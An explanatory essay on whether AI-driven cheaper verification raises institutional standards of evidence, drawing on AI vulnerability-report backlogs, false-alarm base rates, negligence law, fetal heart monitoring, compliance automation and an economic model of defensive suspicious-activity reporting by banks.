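# When AI makes verification cheap, do standards of evidence rise with it?

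## What automation makes cheaper, and what a rising standard would mean

Institutions check claims before relying on them. Courts check that a company has handed over the documents relevant to a lawsuit, banks check payments for signs of money laundering, and programmers check their code for flaws that an attacker could use. An institution's standard of evidence is what it requires before it accepts a claim: how much people check, how often, how reliably, and what happens when a claim fails. Checking by hand is expensive, which long limited what anyone could reasonably demand. Automation, and more recently AI, has lowered the cost. The question is when institutions will respond by asking for more proof, collecting more paperwork, or leaving their requirements alone and keeping the savings.

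The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software, the publicly available code that most other software depends on. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The programmers who maintain the software had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

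### Four costs

Roughly three quarters of those candidates had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. A backlog like this is easy to miss when people speak of "the cost of checking", because the phrase combines the costs of four steps. Running a check means applying the test, as when a model goes through the code or a program screens the payment. The cost of this step is the verification cost in the strict sense. Reporting means writing up the result and sending it to whoever has to know. Reading means working out whether the report is correct and whether it matters. Acting means fixing the flaw, freezing the account or withdrawing the product.

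Automation usually cuts the cost of running checks and reporting results the most. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) relays an example from the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reading them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. The half hour is an assumption and may be too low. Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, and says assessing a report there takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer.

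Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, timed a different kind of checking, audits for legal compliance. They turned parts of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, into 43 automated checks, and compared these with an expert's manual audit of an advisory chatbot in a regulated field. The manual audit took 72 hours. The automated one took 18 and found the same eight problems. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. The comparison covers only one chatbot, and the people who reported the hours had also designed the tool, but the result fits the software case in that most of the work left after automation is reading.

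Reading also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper on scientific publishing, points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader and reviewer has to reconstruct it. Similarly, an outside firm reproduces many of Anthropic's candidate flaws and judges how serious they are, and then the maintainers have to judge them again. Anthropic describes human triage, the sorting of real flaws from false ones, as the "rate limiting step", and says that it holds many confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported for lack of capacity.

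*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and the scarcity of experts raise the cost of human verification (here, reading the results of a check rather than running it). The paper predicts that firms will deploy unverified work instead of waiting for someone to read the results, so hidden risks will build up. This prediction comes from a model rather than a measurement, but it is a useful warning against assuming that work will be held back until its report is read.

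Acting on a report is harder to classify. Stenberg finds that the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw, but Anthropic says that patches take a long time to create. The low number of repairs therefore does not by itself prove a shortage of readers. Counts of those repairs also differ, with the security company VulnCheck reporting 217 and Anthropic 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traced the gap to different definitions of a fix. VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

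### Four ways a standard can rise

If an institution does use what it saves to ask for more, it can require checks on more items, more frequent checks, more reliable evidence, or heavier consequences for a failure.

Auditors already divide up their work in roughly this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor who sees a risk of fraud can change a test's extent (by taking a larger sample or running software over every item), its timing, or its nature (by choosing a procedure that yields more reliable evidence). Timing matches frequency only loosely, since the rule concerns when a test takes place more than how often. The same standard also covers consequences. If the auditor planned to rely on one of the company's internal controls and it turns out not to work, the auditor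 has to test other controls or assume a higher risk and redesign the remaining tests.

The standard for Paul and Nandy's chatbot could have risen in all four ways. Its operators read 50 of its 12,000 answers a day, or 0.4%, and could have widened coverage by reading more. They audited it every quarter but rebuilt its document collection every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its rate of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, which a test after each rebuild would have caught. For reliability, the AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number. Paul and Nandy set the pass mark at the higher of an outside floor, such as a published benchmark, and the level the provider itself documented minus a stated tolerance. Raising the floor or shrinking the tolerance makes the pass mark stricter. Failure also has a consequence in their system,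 because a failed check can hold up a release, which recording the failure in a document would not do.

Running more checks does not by itself raise the standard of evidence. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality and states that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". A badly calibrated scale gives the same wrong weight on the thousandth reading as on the first. Checking more items can raise the standard of evidence because it covers items that nobody had looked at, and AS 1105 accepts testing every item where an auditor can automate the procedure effectively. But the standard of evidence rises only if a failure among the new items would change what somebody accepts. Otherwise, people run the extra checks just to show that they ran them.

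A rule can also get stricter without requiring more evidence. In 2024 the PCAOB cut the time auditors have to assemble their final files from 45 days to 14, but the new deadline does not itself require more evidence in those files. The PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register lists advances in technology among the changes in auditing since 2003.

### Why a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms

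The amount of reading a check creates depends on its errors. A false positive flags something harmless, and a false negative misses something harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the check flags.

Suppose a bank has a million transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its monitor catches 95% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. That produces 950 true alarms, 50 misses and 19,980 false alarms. Recall is 95%, but precision is only about 4.5%, so an investigator who opens an alarm will find nothing wrong about 95 times in 100. Precision is this low even though the monitor is working properly, because illicit transactions are so rare that a small error rate on the rest produces far more false alarms than true ones.

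This is the base-rate problem, named after the base rate, the share of real cases in the whole population. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) analysed it for software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. The same is true of the bank's monitor. If it caught every illicit transaction but still flagged 2% of the rest, precision would rise only to 4.8%. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged only 0.1%, precision would rise to about 49%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a low base rate leaves the people who receive the alarms with a bad choice, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

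Now suppose the monitor becomes cheap enough for the bank to run a second check on everything the first one flagged. The second check has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It confirms 95% of the 950 true alarms, leaving about 903, and 2% of the 19,980 false ones, leaving about 400. Precision rises to about 69%.

Before any check, the odds that a given transaction is illicit are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 47.5 (the 95% detection rate divided by the 2% false-alarm rate), raising them to about 1 to 21. A second independent alarm multiplies them by 47.5 again, to a little better than 2 to 1. Requiring both alarms lowers recall to about 90%, because each check misses one real case in twenty.

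The bank could instead have used the same saving to review more alerts. With a more sensitive setting, the monitor might have caught 99% of illicit transactions and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate ones. Compared with the original setting, it would have found 40 more illicit transactions and raised 79,920 more false alarms.

| What the bank does | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision |
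|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 19,980 | 50 | 4.5% |
| One more suspicious check (99% caught, 10% wrongly flagged) | 990 | 99,900 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Two checks with independent errors | about 903 | about 400 | about 97 | 69% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 903 | 9,990 | about 97 | 8.3% |

If each alarm takes half an hour to read, the single check creates about 10,500 hours of reading, the more sensitive check about 50,000, and the pair of independent checks about 650.

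The good result depends entirely on the two checks being statistically independent. Among harmless transactions, the ones that fool the first check must be no more likely than the others to fool the second, and the same must hold among illicit ones. If both checks react to the same innocent pattern, such as a family sending money abroad every month, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. If it repeats half of them, precision is 8.3% and the bank has gained little. If the checks share all their errors, the second adds no information. Running the same model twice, or two models trained on the same data, is likely to fall somewhere between full independence and completely shared errors. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. That is independence of interest, which guards against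 a different problem, since two honest outsiders who use the same flawed method can still make the same mistakes.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Measuring precision requires somebody to read the flagged items and count the real ones, whereas measuring recall requires a count of what the check missed, which usually nobody has. The 94.2% "true positive rate" on Anthropic's dashboard is a precision figure, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed. It covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and these may not resemble the rest because the program puts the most severe findings first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Even at 94% precision, somebody still has to reproduce each reported flaw to learn that it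 is not among the other 6%.

That is why Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has moved from finding potential flaws to assessing which are real. Some organisations have started to put the effort saved on finding flaws into assessing them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

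### Three views of what institutions will do

On one view, cheaper checking raises the standard, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on its cost, and omitting a precaution that was once extravagant becomes careless. Others expect more reports rather than better proof. People who are punished for missing a case but not for raising a false alarm will report every doubtful one, a pattern economists have modelled formally, and readers will then learn less from each report. A third view is that the effect depends on how the rule is worded. A duty defined by cost or the state of the art changes with the technology, while a fixed requirement stays the same until someone rewrites it.

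## The view that cheaper checking raises the standard

The oldest version of this view comes from negligence law, which decides when someone who caused an accident has to pay for it. People are negligent if they took less than reasonable care, and American judges have long considered the cost of a precaution when deciding whether reasonable care required it. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in that case. Skipping a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L).

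Suppose an eye disease affects one patient in 25,000, a missed case causes a loss worth $500,000, and a test catches every case in time. Testing one patient then prevents an expected loss of $20, so a doctor who skips a $50 test has acted reasonably. If the price falls to $10, skipping the test becomes negligent. The standard has risen even though the law and the risk from the disease are the same as before.

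But the burden also includes the cost of false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients and each false alarm leads to $600 of further examinations, false alarms add $12 for every patient tested. The $10 test then costs $22, more than the $20 it saves, and the doctor would owe it only if its price fell below $8. If each false alarm cost $1,000, the doctor would not owe even a free test.

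Courts also don't apply the formula mechanically. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, argues that judges use cost-benefit reasoning mainly to overturn verdicts that demand too much precaution. They usually let a jury excuse a defendant who left out a precaution that was worth its cost. So when a test becomes cheap, juries are allowed to hold doctors liable for omitting it but are rarely required to.

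### Radios and eye tests

Hand had reasoned similarly about a new technology in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand observed that a suitable receiver had become cheap and reasonably reliable, and he held the tugs liable even though carrying one was not a general custom in the trade. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires (quoted in Gibson, 2008, *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*).

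The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Gibson also quotes, objects to judges doing this. He argues that customs among people who deal with each other repeatedly tend to reflect what is worth paying for, and that a judge has "inferior knowledge and a weaker incentive to get things right".

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the favourite example of Epstein's side. Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists treated her for years before testing her for glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye can destroy sight. By then she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts testified that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under forty, of whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

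Gibson thinks the profession had made a perfectly reasonable judgment about costs and benefits, and notes doubts about whether the test was worth its cost even for older patients. The court had stressed how little one test costs and how much one patient loses. Hand's formula also requires the probability of that loss, and the burden should include false alarms. A later study found that a high percentage of ophthalmologists had already been testing younger patients, so the experts had described the custom wrongly. If that is right, the court was not as far ahead of the profession as it believed.

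The Washington legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that appeared to repeal *Helling*, defining negligence in health care by the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. The original bill had said "practiced", and in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's supreme court took the change to mean that doctors could still be required to do more than their colleagues usually did. *Helling* had become a requirement that rises as checking gets cheaper and does not easily fall again. It did not spread very far, and Gibson describes it as one of the only cases cited for the idea that a court can overrule medical custom.

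### How caution becomes custom

If courts nearly always follow medical custom, a cheap test becomes legally required only once doctors have adopted it. Gibson's theory of "doctrinal feedback" explains how a test can become required without any court deciding that it is worthwhile.

A doctor examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly certain that it is only infected. But a missed cancer could bring a lawsuit, and nobody knows in advance exactly what a jury will count as reasonable care. An ultrasound costs the doctor little, so the doctor orders one despite believing it unnecessary. Once enough doctors with the same worry do this, ultrasounds become ordinary practice, and because courts define reasonable care by ordinary practice, any doctor who skips one is now at risk. A cautious doctor who still wants a margin of safety has to add something else, perhaps a biopsy, and the cycle starts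 again.

For the legal standard to rise this way, it must refer to what people actually do, and people must consistently do more than it requires. Gibson compares this to a speed limit that resets each day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. If tickets are expensive and unpredictable, and driving slowly is only a small inconvenience, everyone stays a bit under the limit and it keeps falling. By the same process, consistent carelessness would weaken the standard of care.

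The cost of checking matters a great deal to the theory, though Gibson was not writing about automation. The loop never starts if every available extra precaution is expensive, and automation supplies cheap ones.

American medicine suits the theory unusually well. Gibson cites a survey of six specialties in which more than nine in ten doctors said they sometimes or often practised defensive medicine, which is care given for fear of a lawsuit rather than for the patient's benefit. Doctors overestimate their chance of being sued by a factor of three. Insurers pay for the additional tests, and doctors often earn a fee for them. A company that pays for its own checks and earns nothing from them has less reason to check too much, so the loop should be weaker there.

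Feedback and Hand's formula both predict rising standards, but under the formula the duty stops growing when one more test would cost more than it saves. Feedback has no such limit, because the courts look at what doctors do without asking whether it was worth doing. Gibson therefore treats the rise as a problem to solve.

### Precautions that people have to repeat

Grady separates durable precautions, which someone buys once and which keep working, from nondurable ones, which someone has to repeat each time. A fire escape is durable, while looking over your shoulder before changing lanes and counting the sponges before closing up a surgical patient are nondurable. Grady calls a lapse in a nondurable precaution a "compliance error" and distinguishes it from having no plan at all. A surgeon who never counts sponges has a bad plan, and a court can judge that plan by its costs and benefits.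 This test is much harder to apply when a surgeon who always counts makes one mistake, because even a sensible level of effort leaves some errors.

De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, give the example of a nurse who has to check a machine 500 times. Four hours of training, at $5,000, gives the nurse a 99% chance of remembering each check, and twenty hours, at $25,000, raises that to 100%. A forgotten check causes harm 2% of the time, and their calculation puts the harm at $100,000. With four hours of training, the nurse can expect to forget five checks, for an expected harm of $10,000. Preventing those lapses would cost another $20,000 in training. Accepting them is cheaper, but the nurse may still be liable whenever one injures a patient.

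Some scholars think liability for reasonable lapses is unfair as well as inefficient. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, point out that reasonable people's attention sometimes lapses, and argue that holding them liable for it distorts the incentives of doctors, drivers and manufacturers.

Automation removes some of these lapses, because software does not forget to run. A device that watches a car's blind spot replaces thousands of glances over the shoulder with one purchase. It probably changes the legal question too. A jury may well forgive a driver for one missed glance, but whether somebody should have installed a cheap and reliable sensor is a question about cost and benefit, which is where Hand's formula works best. To that extent Grady's distinction helps the view that cheap checking raises the standard, since automation turns excusable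 slips into missing equipment. (Juries can forgive missing equipment as well, Grady notes, unless perhaps the omission was deliberate and gross.)

But people still lapse at the next step, because durable precautions usually need repeated ones too. Somebody has to inspect the fire escape, and somebody has to connect a dialysis machine to the patient, watch it and maintain it. Somebody also has to read an automated monitor's alarms. The bank investigator in the earlier example, who finds nothing wrong 95 times in 100, is doing the kind of repetitive work in which people's attention slips. The log will also show which alarm the investigator missed and when, whereas a driver's missed glance leaves no trace. So automation could reduce the number of lapses and still make the remaining ones easier to punish.

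### If compliance costs almost nothing

Legislators and regulators also weigh the cost of what they require, and critics of a proposed rule nearly always say compliance would be too expensive. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will remove this objection. Compliance work consists largely of interpreting rules, keeping up with changes, assessing risks, summarising documents and writing disclosures, and language models can do or help with all of it. Ohm expects the cost to fall so close to zero that people should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden.

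Ohm's evidence includes controlled experiments in which AI tools made law students faster at typical legal tasks and improved their work on most of them. Ohm reviews the obligations in the European Union's AI Act and concludes that AI could at least partly automate every one. Ohm also cites a Hamburg ruling that treated website terms in ordinary language as machine-readable because AI can now read them. This evidence supports the direction of the prediction well, but its support for "zero" is much weaker. Ohm leaves the full proof to later work.

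Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean paperwork, office work and due diligence, including the parts that take judgment. The term excludes whatever the rule makes people do differently. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, Ohm does not count the cost to the police of dismantling their systems and finding other ways to investigate. Of the four costs of checking, then, running and reporting might approach zero, and some of the reading might too, but the claim does not cover acting on the results. A company can still object to a testing rule because a failed test would delay its product.

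Ohm also expects some of the paperwork costs to remain. Running many AI agents takes money and energy. Software cannot fully automate a rule that requires people to deal with each other, as in a review by the board or a public consultation, and ambiguous rules will also be hard to automate. In Paul and Nandy's automated audit, people still spent 14 hours reviewing what the software had flagged.

Some sceptics think AI makes too many mistakes for this work. Ohm replies that if AI cannot manage routine compliance, it plainly needs more regulation. That may be true, but companies would then have to comply at full cost, and Ohm could no longer rely on the argument that AI makes compliance cheap.

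Ohm also warns that if AI can cope with any amount of complexity, lawmakers may write rules that are too technical for people to understand, creating new room for arbitrage, fraud and unfair competition. When people do the compliance work, a law that nobody can follow is a problem for everyone. With AI doing it, requirements would certainly rise if lawmakers wrote such rules, but the standard of evidence might not, because a longer form does not make the claims in it any better supported.

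### A rule that waits for its tools

Even if Ohm is right about future costs, a rule that takes effect before the tools exist will be expensive to comply with until they do. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) focus on this timing problem in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. One generally favours regulating AI and the other generally prefers to hold back, but both expect AI to automate much of the compliance work. They think more of the cost will remain than Ohm does.

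Their list of automatable tasks includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses) and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). It also includes much of the cybersecurity that protects a model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy to run the model), some of the training that makes models behave as intended, and research into how models reach their decisions. Outside computer science, AI could follow changes in the law, file transparency reports, train employees and write to regulators.

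Other tasks are hard to automate, sometimes by definition. Software cannot physically guard a data centre. If a rule requires human red-teaming, a company has to pay people to do it. Better AI also would not shorten a mandatory six-month wait before developers release the weights of their most advanced models.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is an imaginary law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without authorisation. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that could help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology engineer a pathogen, either by raising the chance of success by 50% or by halving the cost. Testing models for this ability currently relies heavily on human experts,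 whom a small company, unlike a large one, may be unable to afford.

Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to:

- tell whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1% of those inside it;
- be available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
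- produce a summary that people could easily interpret and review.

All the numbers are placeholders. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter piece by the same two writers, describes the political bargain behind the idea. People who want regulation agree to wait, and those who don't yet want it commit to it in advance. The result resembles Hand's formula, except that legislators write the threshold into the statute. They decide beforehand what the protection is worth, and only its price can change afterward.

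The bargain could fail if the dangerous capability arrives before the cheap test. The *Lawfare* piece responds that models too weak to automate compliance are probably less dangerous too, at least where the danger grows with general ability, but a specialised biology model might not fit that pattern. The piece also acknowledges that nothing in the draft forces the Secretary to make the determination, so a hostile administration could put it off. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to control.

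The 1% error limits are also harder to work with than they look. Suppose that 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous enough for the law to cover. A test that just meets the limits would flag about 5 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so two in three alarms would be false. Experts would have to sort them out, and the $10,000 cap on the price of the evaluation would not limit the cost of their review. To be 95% confident that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would need to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, even if it missed none of them. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the draft leaves the determination to "reasonable discretion", but that would give less assurance that the test meets the 1% limit.

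O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved tool. One version would treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care. This version would remove the motive behind Gibson's feedback, because a company with guaranteed protection gains nothing legally by doing more. It could also stop the standard from rising again after the trigger had raised it once.

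### A higher standard without better outcomes

A check can be cheap to order and reveal more than the old method, yet do little good. Gibson's main example is electronic fetal monitoring, which continuously records a baby's heart rate during labour. Doctors hoped it would help them spot a lack of oxygen early enough to prevent brain damage or death. The older method is intermittent auscultation, in which a midwife, nurse or doctor listens to the heartbeat at intervals.

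American hospitals had about 1,000 of the electronic monitors in 1972. By 1976, 99% of teaching hospitals had at least one. Doctors used them in about 43% of births in 1980, 62% in 1988 and 85% in 2002. The first randomised trial came only in 1976. The researcher behind it wanted figures to persuade reluctant mothers, but the trial found that monitoring did not improve outcomes.

Many more trials followed. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem‐Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low, 2026), a bulletin of the American College of Nurse-Midwives, describes a Cochrane review that combined 13 of them, with more than 37,000 women. A relative risk of 1 means that an outcome was equally common under both methods, and a relative risk above 1 means that it was more common with continuous monitoring.

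| Outcome with continuous monitoring | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean birth | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Operative vaginal birth (for example, with forceps) | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |

Continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures. But among the babies who had seizures, equal numbers in the two groups had cerebral palsy at age four. Mothers who were monitored continuously also had 63% more caesareans, with the risks that surgery brings.

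The figures for deaths are less conclusive than "no difference" suggests, because they are compatible with anything from 41% fewer deaths to 23% more. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* adds that the Cochrane reviewers graded the evidence on most outcomes as low quality. However, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* cites a pooled estimate that continuous monitoring lowers the odds of death from oxygen deprivation during labour by 58%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 83%. Gibson reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called one such result "statistically unstable" because one fewer death in the comparison group would have changed its significance. A modest benefit remains possible, but the trials do not show the large one that early supporters promised, which included half as many brain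 injuries.

The base-rate problem again explains part of this. Monitors pick up abnormal heart rhythms better than a person who listens at intervals, but most abnormal rhythms do not mean that the baby is in danger. One study that Gibson cites estimated that doctors trying to prevent cerebral palsy this way would perform 2,324 unnecessary interventions for every one that might help.

Obstetricians kept the monitors anyway. Some who publicly favoured auscultation admitted that they would keep using electronic monitoring in their own practices, because parents are more likely to sue over a missing trace than an unnecessary one. An Oklahoma jury had already made a record award against a doctor who did not use a monitor at a birth in 1978. Lawyers also found the paper traces useful as evidence. Gibson accepts that fear of lawsuits was only one cause. Doctors believed in the monitors at first,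 manufacturers promoted them, and patients had read about them. Continuous monitoring is still the most common method in 2026, according to Ostrem‐Niemcewicz and colleagues.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a rising standard is a good sign, but it counts mostly against feedback. Monitoring cost little for the doctor who ordered it, but an estimate from the 1980s put the total cost of monitoring and the extra caesareans at $750 million a year. A court that applied Hand's formula and counted the operations as part of the burden might never have required monitoring. The courts followed custom instead, and monitoring became the custom during the 1980s, after clinical trials had begun to cast doubt on it.

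Better software for reading the traces has not solved the method's problems so far. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested a program that interpreted the traces and alerted staff at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland. All the women had continuous monitoring, and they were randomly assigned to have it with or without the program. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* reports that, among the 46,042 women enrolled, the program made no significant difference to the babies' health at birth or to their development up to the age of two. The same staff cared for both groups, so they may have learned from the program and read the other traces better too, which would have hidden some of its effect. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* offers another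 explanation. The programs in the trials up to 2021 mostly looked for the same features as doctors, which made them like a "second evaluator with similar instructions".

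## The view that cheaper checking produces volume instead of proof

The obstetricians who kept their monitors had more to fear from a missing trace than from an unnecessary one, and American banks are in a similar position. They must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury when a transaction looks illicit. A bank can be fined for missing money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. The safest course is to report every doubtful case, a practice known as defensive filing.

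*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, by the economist Előd Takáts (2006), was the first formal analysis of where this leads. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raises the alarm so often that his cries stop meaning anything. Takáts notes that Riggs Bank was fined $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file reports. Banks faced no such penalty for false alarms, even in the widely publicised case of Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader wrongly reported for money laundering.

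### One bank and one transaction

The model has a single transaction, which is illicit with probability α. The bank can monitor it at a cost of m and get a signal that is either high or low. The signal is high with probability δ if the transaction is illicit and 1 − δ if it is legitimate. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs c. It cannot report without monitoring, because the form requires details.

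The government sees only whether a report arrived. Takáts assumes that a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows, and that nobody can reconstruct the bank's suspicion afterwards. The government then chooses how hard to investigate. Its effort, I, is the probability that it learns the truth, and costs k × I². Catching an illicit transaction is worth ρh to society, where h is the harm done and ρ is the share of that harm that prosecution undoes. The bank pays a fine, F, if the government catches an illicit transaction that the bank did not report.

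Takáts doesn't assign numbers to these values, so suppose that 1% of transactions are illicit and the signal is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that monitoring costs $50, a report costs $100, k is $10,000 and a successful prosecution is worth $120,000.

About 10.8% of transactions then give a high signal, and one in 12 of those is illicit, compared with one in 892 of those with a low signal. If the bank reports only the high signals, the government learns a lot from its reports. The government's best level of effort is the probability of a crime times ρh, divided by 2k, which is 50% for a reported transaction and 0.67% for an unreported one.

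If the bank reports everything, every transaction comes with a report and the chance that any one of them is illicit is 1%, exactly as it would be if the bank had reported nothing. The government's best effort is then 6% across the board. Out of a million transactions, of which 10,000 are illicit, it would catch about 4,500 with selective reports and only 600 with a report on everything. Its average effort is 6% in both cases, but selective reports let it concentrate that effort where the crimes are. (Concentrated effort costs more, because costs rise with the square of effort, but in this example the additional prosecutions are worth it.)

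If a bank neither monitors nor reports, the government also makes 600 catches, but the bank spends nothing. Takáts therefore ranks reporting everything as the worst of the three outcomes.

### The range of useful fines

To get selective reports, the government has to set a fine high enough to make the bank monitor but low enough that the bank won't report a low signal.

Take the lower limit first. Without monitoring, the bank leaves every illicit transaction unreported. By monitoring and reporting the high signals, it catches a share δ of them and reduces its expected fine by αδI₀F, where I₀ is the government's effort on unreported transactions. This costs the bank m, plus c whenever the signal is high, which happens with probability p. The bank will monitor only if the fine is at least

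F* = (m + pc) ÷ (αδI₀)

For the upper limit, consider a bank that has just received a low signal. It can pay c to file a report anyway, or stay silent and face an expected fine of q₀I₀F, where q₀ is the probability that a transaction with a low signal is illicit. It will stay silent only if the fine is no more than

F** = c ÷ (q₀I₀)

In the example, useful fines run from about $1.0 million to $13.3 million. But there is no guarantee that such a range exists, because F* can be higher than F**. When the two formulas are compared, I₀ cancels out, and the range exists only if

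m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ)

With a $100 report, the right-hand side is $792, far above the $50 cost of monitoring. But the right-hand side is proportional to c, the cost of a report, so the condition can fail when reports are very cheap. If a report cost $5 and monitoring still cost $50, the right-hand side would be about $40. Any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would then also make it report everything, so the government would do best to set the fine at zero and manage without the bank's help.

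### When costs fall and the fine stays the same

Takáts warned that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and could lead to crying wolf, but did not calculate an example. This one uses the paper's formulas and assumes that both costs fall tenfold, to $5 for monitoring and $10 for a report. The range of useful fines then drops to between $0.1 million and $1.3 million. If the government kept the fine at $5 million, which was sensible before costs fell, the bank would now report everything.

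The bank's expected costs per transaction under the $5 million fine show why:

| What the bank does | At the old costs | At a tenth of the old costs |
|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | $336 | $336 |
| Monitors and reports only high signals | $94 | $40 |
| Monitors and reports everything | $150 | $15 |

A bank that doesn't report a low signal faces an expected fine of about $38. Filing a report to avoid that fine is worthwhile if the report costs $10 but not if it costs $100, even though the bank is no more suspicious of the transaction and the law hasn't changed.

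It matters a great deal which of the two costs falls:

| What changes | Useful fines | Does a $5 million fine still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.0 million to $13.3 million | Yes |
| Monitoring falls to $5 | $0.26 million to $13.3 million | Yes |
| A report falls to $10 | $0.84 million to $1.3 million | No |
| Both fall | $0.10 million to $1.3 million | No |
| Both fall, and the signal is right 95% of the time | $0.18 million to $5.9 million | Yes |

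Cheaper monitoring on its own widens the range, because F** does not depend on m. Lower verification costs therefore never cause crying wolf in this model, but cheaper reporting does. Automation usually makes both cheaper, so the model's implications for AI are more worrying than if only verification got cheaper.

In the last row, the technology that cuts the costs also halves the signal's error rate. The old fine then works again, because the bank can be more confident that a low signal means an innocent customer. The model therefore predicts volume instead of proof mainly where AI makes reports cheaper but doesn't make the suspicion behind them much more accurate.

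AI could also undermine the assumption that a bank has to monitor before it can report. Takáts cites an official estimate that compliance officers spent between half an hour and three hours on each SAR. If software can write a plausible report about a transaction nobody has examined, a bank can report everything and save the cost of monitoring. At the original costs, that saving would reduce the highest useful fine from $13.3 million to about $5.8 million.

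### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines, contrary to the economist Gary Becker's well-known argument for the heaviest possible penalties. Takáts replies that the banks in the model are honest informants rather than criminals, so a heavier fine distorts what they tell the government instead of deterring a crime. Regulators could also promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

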